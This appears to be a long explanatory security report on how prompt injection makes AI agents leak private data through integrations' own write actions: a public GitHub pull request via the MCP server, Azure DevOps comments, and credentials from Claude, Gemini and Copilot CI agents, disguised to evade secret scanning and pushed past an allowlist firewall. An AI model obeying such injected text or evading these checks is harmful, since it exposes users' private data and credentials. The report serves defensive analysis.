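# How stolen data leaves through an AI integration's own write actions

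## What an AI integration can write, and how address filters are meant to stop leaks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as searching a folder or answering an email, and the surrounding software carries it out. To act on an outside service, the agent needs an integration, which is software that lets it read from the service and act on it with the permissions of a user or an organisation. Companies connect agents to GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code; Jira, where teams track tasks and support requests; and Salesforce, where sales staff keep customer records.

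In 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed a series of attacks on such integrations. An outsider planted text where an agent would read it, and the agent then copied private data into a comment, a ticket reply or an image address that the outsider could read. Security specialists call this movement of data exfiltration. Data leaked even from several products that already filtered outgoing addresses.

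### Reading, writing and borrowed permissions

Many integrations follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call the tools of outside services. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's tools to agents. In the exchange described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the AI application requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The application then combines the tools of all connected servers into one list for the model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the call, and the server performs the operation and returns the result for the model to read.

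Tools under the Model Context Protocol specification are "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the conversation, without a person starting each call. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to prevent exfiltration. Because these are only recommendations, an application can conform to the standard and still let an agent write without asking.

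GitHub's documentation for its MCP server (GitHub, 2026) lists some tools that only read, such as those that fetch a file, search code or view an issue (a bug report or request attached to a project). It also lists tools that write, which can comment on an issue, add files to a repository (a project's store of code), open a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a repository) or create a gist (a short shared file that can be made public). Atlassian's server lets agents create, edit and comment on work items in Jira and update pages in Confluence, the company's shared document system. Administrators can switch reading, writing and searching on or off separately. The term "write action" covers any operation that leaves something on a service or sends a request out, for example by sending an email or loading an image.

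An agent that does a person's work has to see what that person sees. Services already keep accounts and permissions for people, so the integration uses the person's account. The user signs in and authorises it, or gives it an access token, a string that stands in for a password. Atlassian states that its server never grants access beyond what the user already has. That rule keeps the agent out of a colleague's restricted files, but the agent can still reach everything the user can, both private and public. In GitHub's documentation, the tool that fetches a file and the tool that posts a comment require the same permission. When an agent posts something it should not, GitHub therefore receives a valid request from an authorised account that is allowed to post.

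### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Suppose a bicycle shop connects an agent to its help desk. Someone who has no account at the shop and hasn't broken into its systems sends a message asking about a late delivery. The message also contains a note, in white text on a white background, asking any assistant that handles it to look up the last ten orders and include the buyers' names and addresses in its reply. When an employee tells the agent to work through the morning's messages, it reads both the question and the note, and may act on both.

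This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is so hard to remove. SQL injection is an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Engineers largely solved it by making the database itself keep commands separate from data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting for them. In the shop example, the sender cannot open the order book, so they get the shop's agent to open it for them.

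Models now fall for prompt injection less often than they did. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail, because training leads the model to refuse. But the company also describes a 2025 email, written like ordinary office correspondence, that succeeded in half of the tests. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, regards even a 95% detection rate as a failure in security work, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). OpenAI and David C give much the same engineering advice, which is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what a deceived agent can do.

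### Three conditions for theft

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data (the bicycle shop's order book), it reads untrusted content (the stranger's message), and it can communicate outward (the reply). The theft fails if any one is missing. An agent with no private data has nothing to leak, and an agent that reads only trusted text never reads the attacker's note. An agent that cannot send anything out may follow the note, but it cannot pass the data on.

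OpenAI uses a similar pair of terms from conventional security analysis. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sinks can include sending information to a third party, following a link, or using a tool.

MCP makes it easy to assemble all three conditions by accident. In a post on tool annotations (short labels a server uses to describe its tools, such as "read-only"), Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. The danger then comes from the combination, so inspecting any single server will miss it. The post cites a demonstration in which a calendar server passed malicious text from a calendar event to the agent, and the attacker gained control through a separate tool for running code.

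A single integration can also be enough to leak data. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues filed by strangers, read private repositories, and expose their contents in a pull request. The outward communication was an ordinary write to the same service the data came from. This is easy to overlook because "communicating outward" suggests contact with an unfamiliar machine, while the agent here used only GitHub.

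In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison judges that outward communication is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. That is plausible for a chatbot that summarises documents, but less so for an integration, which people install largely so that the agent can file tickets or open pull requests for them. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that withholds every writing tool, and according to Model Context Protocol, about 17% of users turn it on.

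### The two requirements of a write-back channel

A write-back channel is exfiltration through a write action that the integration has by design. It has two requirements:

- The agent may perform the write.
- The attacker is in the audience, meaning everyone who can read the object once the agent has written it.

The agent's permissions determine whether it can write to an object. Whether an outsider can read what it writes depends on where the object is, so the same tool can leak data in one place and not in another. Anyone on the internet can read an agent's comment on an issue in a public GitHub repository, but only people with access can read one in a private repository. A reply to a support ticket may reach only one outsider, which is enough if that person wrote the injection. A page in a company's internal Confluence space normally has no outside readers, so an agent that copies a secret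 there has put it where it doesn't belong but hasn't sent it to an outsider.

The audience for something an agent has written can also change. GitHub's tool for creating repositories makes them private unless the caller chooses otherwise, and Atlassian lists managing permissions among the things its server can do in Confluence. An agent with tools like these could in principle meet the second requirement on its own, by writing something in private and then opening it to outsiders.

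The attacker can do all of this with an ordinary account on the service, or with just a browser if the page is public. They don't need to rent a server or register a domain.

### Why loading an image sends data

An agent can send data out by displaying an image, because loading the image sends a request that can carry data. Chat applications commonly let a model format its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, in which a picture is written as an address. When the model's answer contains a picture, the application turns it into an image element on the page, and the browser fetches the file from the server at that address. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that the browser does this automatically, without a click from the user.

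An image's address can contain text after the server's name, and the browser sends that text with its request. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). If an injection has led the model to put a customer's email address into the image address, the server's owner can read it in the log, even if no picture ever appears. In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko showed that ChatGPT could leak conversations this way, using a one-pixel image, according to Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023). Link previews and pages that an agent fetches in the background can leak data in the same way.

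Loading an image can therefore count as a write action, because it adds a line to a server's log that anyone with access to the log can read. Some vendors use an image proxy, a server of their own that fetches outside images for the user, so that the browser contacts only the vendor.

### What the filters inspect

Three kinds of control restrict where requests may go. They differ mainly in where they act.

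| Control | Where it acts | What it inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Egress filter | At the edge of a network, or of the closed environment in which an agent runs | The destination of each outgoing connection, usually its domain |
| URL allowlist | In the agent's software, before it opens, fetches or displays an address | The domain or, in stricter versions, the whole address |
| Content Security Policy (CSP) | In the user's browser, under a rule that arrives with the web page | The domain of each image or other item that the page tries to load |

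Willison's collection of cases has an example of each. Anthropic's Claude Cowork limits an agent's outgoing traffic by default to a list of domains. Google's programming tool Antigravity has a list of domains that its browser may visit. Salesforce used a CSP to keep its pages from loading images from untrusted sources. In *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*, veganmosfet (2025) found that Dify, a platform for building chatbots, applied no such policy to images by default and could therefore load them from any domain.

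All three controls are meant to stop the same leak, in which the agent or the browser sends data to a server that the attacker owns. The attacker's domain is not on the list, so the control blocks the request. It does not have to recognise the secret or detect the injection, so it works just as well when the model follows the injected instructions. This is why the Model Context Protocol relies on network controls or sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment) for any guarantee against exfiltration, and treats the labels on tools as hints.

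A list of trusted domains has known weaknesses even against this leak. OpenAI points to redirects, where an address on a trusted site immediately forwards the visitor elsewhere, and to the frequent false alarms of a strict list, which get people used to clicking through warnings. Under its own safeguard, ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web has already recorded that exact address in full. OpenAI reasons that an address which existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. It says this guarantee covers only data leaking through the address itself when an agent fetches something. The text of a GitHub comment travels in the body of a request, so a check on the address does not cover it.

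Vendors came to rely on checking addresses partly because of image leaks in chat products. These were the first widespread form of the problem, and an early response was to block images from unknown domains. GitHub did this for its programming assistant Copilot Chat in June 2024, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*. OpenAI received a report of the ChatGPT leak in April 2023 but began to address it only that December, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Its approach was looser: the application checked whether each image was "safe" before showing it. Amazon went further and stopped its business assistant Q from producing links at all, Willison noted in January 2024.

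Address filters barely limit a chatbot, because its answers rarely need images from unfamiliar servers. But a filter for a GitHub integration has to allow GitHub, where the attacker can also have an account.

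## A public pull request: the GitHub MCP server

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, an AI security company in Zurich, showed that an outsider with only a GitHub account could get private data out of someone else's repositories just by writing an issue. The victim's own agent retrieved the data through GitHub's official MCP server and published it in a public pull request.

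### From an issue to a pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the demonstration. The researchers set up an account with one public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones, containing personal projects and sensitive details about the account's owner. The owner used Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, connected to the account through the MCP server. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then newly released.

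The outsider began by opening an issue in the Pacman repository, which GitHub normally lets anyone do when a repository is public. The issue read like a fan's suggestion that the project say more about its author, and it asked for changes to the readme, the file that introduces a project. Nothing happened until the owner asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues, a routine request that didn't mention any private repository.

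The agent fetched the issues and followed the instructions in the planted one. It read the private repositories to find out about the author, which put their contents into the model's context (the text that the model works from). It then wrote what it found into a new version of the readme and opened a pull request in the Pacman repository. The pull request exposed the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, along with the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

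As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, everyone can see a pull request in a public repository, even while the readme itself stays unchanged. GitHub displays the proposed text so that people can review it before a merge. The repository's owner can decline the pull request, but the outsider may already have copied the salary by then, and a closed pull request stays visible.

Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, so the attack also needs an owner who isn't looking closely. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, users who confirm every call grow tired of it, and a confirmation protects them only if they check all the details of the action. In the demonstration, the clearest warning would have come early,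 when the agent asked to read a private repository during a job about a public one. An owner who missed that would have had to read the proposed readme to notice anything wrong.

The researchers showed one successful run, on an account they had set up themselves. They gave no success rate and reported no real victims. Although their experiments focused on Claude Desktop, they wrote that the weakness affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. They are right about permissions, because any agent with the same access can make the same calls, but access doesn't determine whether a model will follow the instructions in a particular issue. The researchers also wrote that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors missed the attack, but they didn't name the detectors.

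### Where the requests went

According to heise online, the MCP server connects directly to GitHub's APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use the site. People can run this open-source program on their own computers or use a version that GitHub hosts on a domain of its own. Either way, the agent in the demonstration makes only four kinds of request.

| What the agent did | Request | Destination | Private data |
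|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the open issues | Read issues in the public repository | GitHub | None |
| Followed the planted issue | Read the private repositories | GitHub | Arrived in GitHub's replies |
| Wrote the new readme text | Add a commit (a saved set of changes) to the public repository | GitHub | Left in the body of the request |
| Proposed the change | Open a pull request in the public repository | GitHub | Already in the commit |

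A commit to a public repository is public, so the data was exposed before the agent opened the pull request. The pull request mainly made the data easy to find. The outsider could then read it on GitHub's website. Claude Desktop also exchanged text with Anthropic, which ran the model, but the outsider neither had nor needed access to that traffic.

An egress filter that allowed only GitHub and Anthropic would therefore have let everything through. Even a filter that allowed GitHub traffic only for the owner's account would have passed these requests, because the public repository belonged to the owner and the agent sent nothing to the outsider's account.

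The owner didn't need an unusual configuration for this. GitHub's server loads the tools for repositories, issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025), and these tools cover every row of the table.

### One repository per session, and monitoring

Earlier attacks on MCP had relied on "tool poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with a tool, for example by hiding instructions in its description. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner stress that their attack works with fully trusted, uncompromised tools. The server worked as documented, and they found no flaw in its code. They call the pattern a "toxic agent flow", meaning that an injection sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls. They concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching its server and that the protection had to come from the system around the agent, and they made two proposals.

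The first is to limit an agent to one repository per session. The researchers wrote this as a rule for Guardrails, their company's software for checking tool calls. The rule compares the repository and owner named in one call with those in another, and reports a violation if either differs. In the demonstration, the agent started with the Pacman repository, so the rule would have stopped it when it tried to read a private one. The private data would never have entered the context, so no later write could have leaked it. The rule does not need to recognise the injection or judge the readme's text.

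The rule also blocks some legitimate work. A programmer who fixes a shared library and then updates the application that depends on it needs two repositories in one session. The rule forbids this even if both are public, or if both are private and have the same readers. Information-flow labels, which track how secret each piece of data is, would allow a narrower rule. A search across all of a user's repositories doesn't name a single repository, so it needs separate treatment. The rule also doesn't help when the secret and the public comment belong to the same repository, which can happen when an attacker wants the credentials of the repository's automated pipelines.

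Invariant Labs offers the rule as a more flexible form of an older principle: give a program access only to what it needs. An access token limited to the Pacman repository would have been enough for the owner's request and would have stopped the theft just as well. The researchers consider such tokens too rigid for agents. That is a fair complaint for an assistant that moves between projects all day, but less so for an agent that only sorts issues in one public project.

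Their second proposal is continuous monitoring of tool calls. MCP-scan, another of the company's products, can run as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers and scan the calls. It also leaves a record that investigators can use afterwards. An alert that arrives after the agent has published the readme text is too late to keep the salary private. An earlier signal is that the agent read private repositories during a task about public issues, before it wrote anything.

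Invariant Labs was selling the tools it recommended. DevClass judged that such tools are not a complete fix either, and Willison wrote in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that he didn't know the best fix. He advised users to be very careful with anything that meets all three of his conditions for theft.

### What secret scanning catches

On 13 August 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to the hosted version of its MCP server. The server now scans the inputs of every tool call that involves a public repository, such as comment text or new file contents. If it finds a secret, it blocks the call, returns an explanation the agent can use, and normally offers a link for a user who wants to go ahead anyway. GitHub presented the feature partly as a defence against prompt injections that try to leak credentials through a tool call.

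The scan was free and at first covered only public repositories, which anyone can read. According to GitHub's documentation, it now also covers private repositories with GitHub Advanced Security, a paid package. It is on by default for both and checks actions such as creating an issue as well as code changes.

GitHub uses "secret" here in a narrow sense, giving tokens, keys and credentials as examples. Machines generate most of these, and many have a fixed prefix, a set length or a limited range of characters, so a program can recognise them anywhere. A salary is a number that could also be a download count or a Pacman score. The plan to move to South America is ordinary prose, and "Jupiter Star" could be the name of anything. These facts were private because of where the agent had found them, which a scanner can't determine from the outgoing text alone.

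If the scanner had been running in May 2025, it would have inspected the new readme text, because the repository was public, but it would have found no credential there. GitHub warns in its announcement that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". It also lists behaviour outside tool calls and any channel the server doesn't scan among the remaining risks.

The scanner still prevents one of the most damaging outcomes. If a private repository had contained a working access token in a format the scanner detects, and the agent had copied it into the readme, the server would have blocked the call by default. Unlike a leaked salary, a stolen token can give access to other systems. The remaining weak point is the bypass link, since a user who approves tool calls without reading them may approve the bypass too.

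GitHub later added another scan with a similar name. It became generally available in May 2026, after a preview that began in March, according to GitHub (2026). A programmer can have an agent check new code for credentials before committing it or opening a pull request. The scan is meant to catch honest mistakes, such as a password left in a test file. It runs only if the agent calls it, so it won't stop an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. The server also doesn't load the scan's tools by default, according to GitHub's instructions for the feature.

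### Withholding what outsiders write

In December 2025, GitHub's server also began stripping hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. This filter is on by default, but it wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, because the owner could have read the planted issue on the website.

An optional setting called lockdown mode goes further. In public repositories, it makes the server withhold issues, pull requests and comments written by anyone without push access, which is permission to change the repository's code directly. GitHub's description of the setting gives almost the same scenario as Invariant Labs, in which an outsider writes an issue to trigger an automated agent and take it over. Lockdown mode is meant to keep such an issue from reaching the model. This qualifies the researchers' view that GitHub could not solve the problem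 from its side, because GitHub knows who wrote each issue and its server can filter issues by author.

But the owner had asked the agent to look at the open issues, and in a public project many of those come from people without push access. Lockdown mode would hide their bug reports from the agent along with the attack. DevClass had already raised this objection in May 2025, when someone proposed such a filter for the server, and called the idea "interesting but crude".

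For an owner who only wants a summary of the issues, the server's read-only mode is an easier fix. Since December 2025, users have also been able to load individual tools, so an agent can have the tool that reads issues without the one that opens pull requests. GitHub promoted this mainly as a way to keep descriptions of unused tools from taking up space in the model's context, but it also closes write-back channels that a task doesn't need. Neither option helps an owner who wants the agent to fix the bugs and propose the changes.

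### A leak between projects in Azure DevOps

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported a similar leak through Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies keep their code, internal documentation and release pipelines. *Invisible Ink* (2026), published by the security vendor Secure.com, describes the attack. An attacker hides instructions in a pull request, and a developer asks an agent to review it. The agent uses the developer's permissions to open a confidential wiki page in another project, then posts the contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. Manifold Security confirmed this with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Microsoft had acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when the finding was published.

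The attacker in this case was a contributor with access to one project, while the reviewer had access to several. Data can therefore leak without leaving a company's own systems, if it reaches an employee or contractor who has no right to see it. A filter on outgoing traffic doesn't stop this, because the comment stays inside Azure DevOps.

*Invisible Ink* recommends limiting the agent's token to the project under review, which is close to Invariant's rule. Users can also restrict the Microsoft-hosted version of the server to read-only operations, according to Microsoft's documentation. An agent restricted this way could still open the wiki page, but it could not post the contents in a comment.

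## Comments and commits from agents behind a firewall: Comment and Control

The Pacman attack needed an owner to ask Claude to look at the issues and let it call its tools. Many projects now run agents on GitHub's machines, where some start automatically. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that outsiders could make three such agents publish the credentials they ran with. One of the three, GitHub's Copilot Agent, ran behind a network firewall, but its credentials still got out in an ordinary commit.

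### Agents in a build pipeline

GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. A project's workflow file lists jobs to run when something happens in the repository, such as a new pull request or a comment on an issue. GitHub runs these jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft (2026), GitHub designed the service for fixed routines, such as running tests or publishing a release. An agent instead reads the text of the issue or pull request and decides from it what to do next.

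The jobs need credentials, which the runner commonly holds as environment variables (named values that a program can look up while it runs). These include a GitHub token for the repository and the API key for the agent's model, which the AI company uses to identify the project and bill it. Depending on the workflow, the runner may also hold credentials for cloud accounts or for publishing software packages, which a thief could use to do far more damage than running up a bill.

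An issue filed by an outsider can be enough to start the workflow. Guan regards this as the main difference from ordinary prompt injection, where the attacker has to wait for someone to run an agent.

GitHub has two safeguards for pull requests. Outsiders normally prepare their changes in a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account. By default, GitHub withholds the project's secrets from workflows that start from a fork, though some projects override this. Maintainers, the people who run a project, can also require their own approval before an outsider's pull request starts a workflow. Neither safeguard applies to workflows that start from an issue.

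Such agents are common enough for researchers to study in large numbers. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted actions, which are ready-made components that a workflow can call. That figure is the number of actions studied, not an estimate of how many are vulnerable.

### A review comment and an issue comment

Guan named the attack "Comment and Control" after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hijacked computers. In this attack, GitHub replaces that server and carries both the instructions and the stolen data. His account of 15 April 2026, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), covers three products.

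| Product | Attacker's text | What starts the agent | Credentials taken | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | The pull request | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Comment on the pull request, and the workflow's log |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue, and comments on it | The issue or a comment | Gemini API key | Comment on the issue |
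| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot | Four tokens and keys, including a GitHub token | File in a commit |

Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities and posts its findings as comments. It copied the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt. It also started Claude without restricting its tools and passed it every environment variable. Guan opened a pull request in a test repository with a title containing instructions for Claude to run commands. Claude included the results, including credentials, in its report as a "security finding", and the action then posted the report as a comment.

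Claude didn't have to call a posting tool for this, because the surrounding software publishes whatever the model reports. Removing the agent's ability to post would not have prevented it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* treats this route as a separate pattern, in which the attacker influences a later script through the model's output.

The sample workflow in the documentation for Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* lets the job read the code but not change it, which is sensible because a reviewer has no reason to change the code. The workflow also lets the job write to pull requests, which is the permission this attack needs.

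The credentials also appeared in GitHub's log of the workflow run. Guan considers the log the stealthier route because few people read it. A maintainer may notice an odd comment and delete it, but a key in the log doesn't show up in the discussion.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests made from forks, so an outsider could steal the keys this way only from a project that gives its secrets to outsiders' pull requests. Guan reports that such projects exist but not how many, so it is harder to judge how exposed real projects were.

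The Gemini attack didn't have that obstacle, because it began with an issue. Gemini CLI Action puts the issue's title, body and comments into the agent's prompt. The researchers opened an issue, then added comments that each pushed the agent further. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the injected text overrode Gemini's safety instructions by imitating a section of trusted content. The agent then posted its own API key in a public comment on the issue.

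### Three extra layers around Copilot Agent

Copilot Agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, takes an issue, writes the code for it and opens a pull request. Only people with write access to the repository can assign it work, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, so the attacker needs a maintainer's unwitting help.

Guan's issue contained a short, harmless debugging request. The real instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out when it displays a page. A maintainer reading the issue in the normal view would have seen only the request, but the agent received the comment too. The security company Trail of Bits had reported in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* in August 2025 that GitHub removed HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot, but the hidden instructions got through in Guan's demonstration.

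GitHub had added three layers of runtime protection around the agent, beyond the model's training and prompt. The first removed sensitive environment variables from the agent's command line but left them in the agent's main program and in an MCP server on the same machine, where the agent's commands could read them. All four credentials came from the MCP server's process.

The second layer is secret scanning, which here checks each commit before the agent pushes it (uploads it to GitHub). Unlike the salary in the Pacman case, the stolen data was the kind of secret that scanners look for. The scanner didn't recognise it because the agent had followed an instruction to disguise it first.

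The third layer is the firewall. The agent saved the disguised data as a 158-kilobyte file, then committed and pushed it to GitHub as part of its pull request. The attacker only had to download the file and undo the disguise.

### Why the firewall allowed the push

The firewall is an egress filter with an allowlist, and GitHub turns it on by default. In its *Application card*, a general description of the Copilot agents, GitHub says the firewall is meant to prevent data exfiltration. GitHub was more cautious in the firewall's own documentation at the time of Guan's post. It described the firewall as protection for common scenarios, warned that sophisticated attacks might get around it, and advised customers not to treat it as a comprehensive solution.

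According to that documentation, the firewall allows a recommended list of places from which programmers download software packages and similar files, though a customer can switch this list off. The firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub.

Trail of Bits published the beginning of the firewall's allowlist as it appeared in the log of a Copilot run. The first entry was the machine's own address, followed by GitHub's main site and the domains from which GitHub serves files. Trail of Bits was studying how an attacker could get malicious code in through these entries. In its attack, the agent downloaded a script from a GitHub repository that the attacker controlled, and the script planted a backdoor in the agent's pull request. The same entries can also let a project's credentials out.

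GitHub can't simply delete them, because the agent has to fetch the project's code and deliver its work by pushing a commit. Guan's stolen file also left in a pushed commit.

A more precise list wouldn't have stopped Guan's commit either. The firewall's custom rules can allow a single path on a site and block the rest. If GitHub used such a rule to allow only the project's repository on its own site, the rule would block Trail of Bits' download, because the script was in a different repository. It would still allow Guan's commit, because that commit, like the Pacman readme, went to the repository where the agent was supposed to be working.

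When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command involved, which gives maintainers a useful sign of an attack. But a permitted push triggers no warning, so the only visible clue in Guan's case was the strange file.

Copilot's other restrictions make it harder for a bad change to reach the project's main code. The agent can push only to branches (separate lines of work) set aside for Copilot, and the person who assigned the task can't approve the resulting pull request. These rules don't prevent secrets from leaking, because a commit to a public repository is exposed before anyone reviews it, as in the Pacman case.

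The firewall also has a gap that Guan didn't need. It covers only programs that the agent starts from its command line, not MCP servers, so stolen data that an agent wrote through an MCP server would bypass it.

GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), published twelve days before Guan's post, introduced settings that let organisations configure the firewall for all their repositories at once and stop individual projects from adding their own exceptions. This helps prevent careless additions to the allowlist. According to GitHub's current documentation, the firewall settings now also apply to Copilot's code reviewer, but the hosts used to interact with GitHub are still always allowed and MCP servers are still exempt.

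### Bounties and narrow fixes

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens, according to The Next Web, and after learning that it could, raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical. In November it paid a $100 bounty for the report. It also blocked the one command that had revealed the credentials. Guan considers this inadequate because other commands give the same result, and he recommends allowing only the few tools a reviewer needs. He told SecurityWeek, for its article *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that the attack still worked in principle with different instructions, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

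Anthropic replied that it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection. It now warns of this in its documentation and tells maintainers to use the action only on pull requests they trust and to require approval for all outside contributors. That advice is sound, but following it gives up much of the action's benefit, because a public project has the most reason to want an automatic security review when the code comes from a stranger.

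Google paid $1,337 for the Gemini report. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix added more warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged. Such warnings may make attacks fail more often, but an injection that gets past them can do as much harm as before.

GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, calling it a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then sent evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to stop this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the problem as a known "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to further restrict access to the variables.

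Also in March, GitHub published a security roadmap for Actions that included an egress firewall and secrets with a narrower scope, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. The narrower scope would leave less for a hijacked agent to find. The firewall would probably have the same weakness as Copilot's.

### The missing advisories

None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software flaws. The Next Web reports this as Guan's main complaint. Companies scan their software against this catalogue, and the scans miss flaws that have no entry. Anthropic's sample workflow always loads the newest version of the action, so projects that copied it would have received the fix automatically. Many security-conscious projects instead pin the action to one version to avoid tampered updates,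 and they received no notice that they should change it.

An advisory normally names the version that fixes a flaw, but no version removes prompt injection, which is a weakness of the model. This partly explains the vendors' silence, though it doesn't fully account for the Claude case, where Anthropic had rated the problem as critical and changed the code in response. Anthropic could have told users which version included the change and warned them that the protection was incomplete.

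Vendors do publish advisories for ordinary programming errors in the same products. Nine days after Guan's post, an advisory reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) announced stricter controls on tools and trusted folders in Gemini CLI and its action. In June, a CVE with the maximum severity of 10 followed for a flaw that let attackers run code on the runner through a malicious settings file, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026).

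### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

Guan's post describes demonstrations, not thefts from real projects, but Microsoft found attackers attempting similar injections against several vendors' AI workflows in public repositories. In one attempt, an issue led an agent to open a pull request with hidden code that, if merged, would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to a documentation site. The repository was a fork of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

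In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested such workflows systematically, using temporary repositories to run eleven attack scenarios on five real workflows from four AI providers. Earlier benchmarks had only simulated the agent's tool calls, which left out how GitHub handles permissions and credentials. Two of the attacks, which used a project's configuration files, also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

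In its own tests, Microsoft found another flaw in Claude Code Action, a more general Anthropic product that can review or change code. Anthropic had already put the agent's command line in a closed environment without the sensitive variables, but the tool for reading files ran outside that environment and could still reach the API key. An injection could then make the agent post the key in an issue comment, in a form that secret scanning missed. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to those files on 5 May.

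This finding limits what a project can gain from Guan's advice to remove unneeded tools. A code reviewer may not need a command line, but it does need to read files, and here that access was enough for the attack. Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine untrusted text, access to secrets, and the ability to write or communicate outward, a list close to Willison's three conditions. For an agent that answers strangers in public, access to secrets is the easiest of the three to give up. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer system that assumes an agent will "abuse legitimate channels". It keeps secrets away from the agent and checks what the agent wants to write before publishing it.

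## A workflow allowed to write one comment: GitLost

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, a preview feature, on the assumption that outsiders would sometimes hijack the agent. In July 2026, Noma Security showed that an issue in a public repository could still make such an agent publish text from a private one. The agent had no permission to write to GitHub and could only request a single comment, which a separate job then posted.

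### How GitHub meant to contain the agent

A team writes an agentic workflow as a text file, with settings at the top and plain-language instructions below. The settings list the events that start the workflow, the agent's permissions and the writes it may request. GitHub's software converts the file into a regular Actions workflow, in which an agent such as Claude or Copilot follows the instructions. GitHub suggests using these workflows to sort new issues, investigate failed tests and keep documentation up to date.

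All the programs in an ordinary Actions job run at the same level of trust on one virtual machine. In its March 2026 account of the new design, GitHub warns that an agent hijacked in such a job could read credentials, interfere with MCP servers and contact any host on the internet. Agentic Workflows therefore run the agent in a container, a closed environment on the machine, and keep the credentials in other containers. One holds the key for the model and forwards the agent's requests to the model, and another holds the tokens for the MCP servers. The agent can use the model and read from GitHub without seeing either kind of credential. In Comment and Control, by contrast, Copilot's agent could find tokens in a neighbouring program.

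A coding agent needs the compilers and scripts on the machine, so GitHub lets it read the machine's files but replaces selected folders with empty ones. The agent's internet traffic must pass through a firewall with an allowlist.

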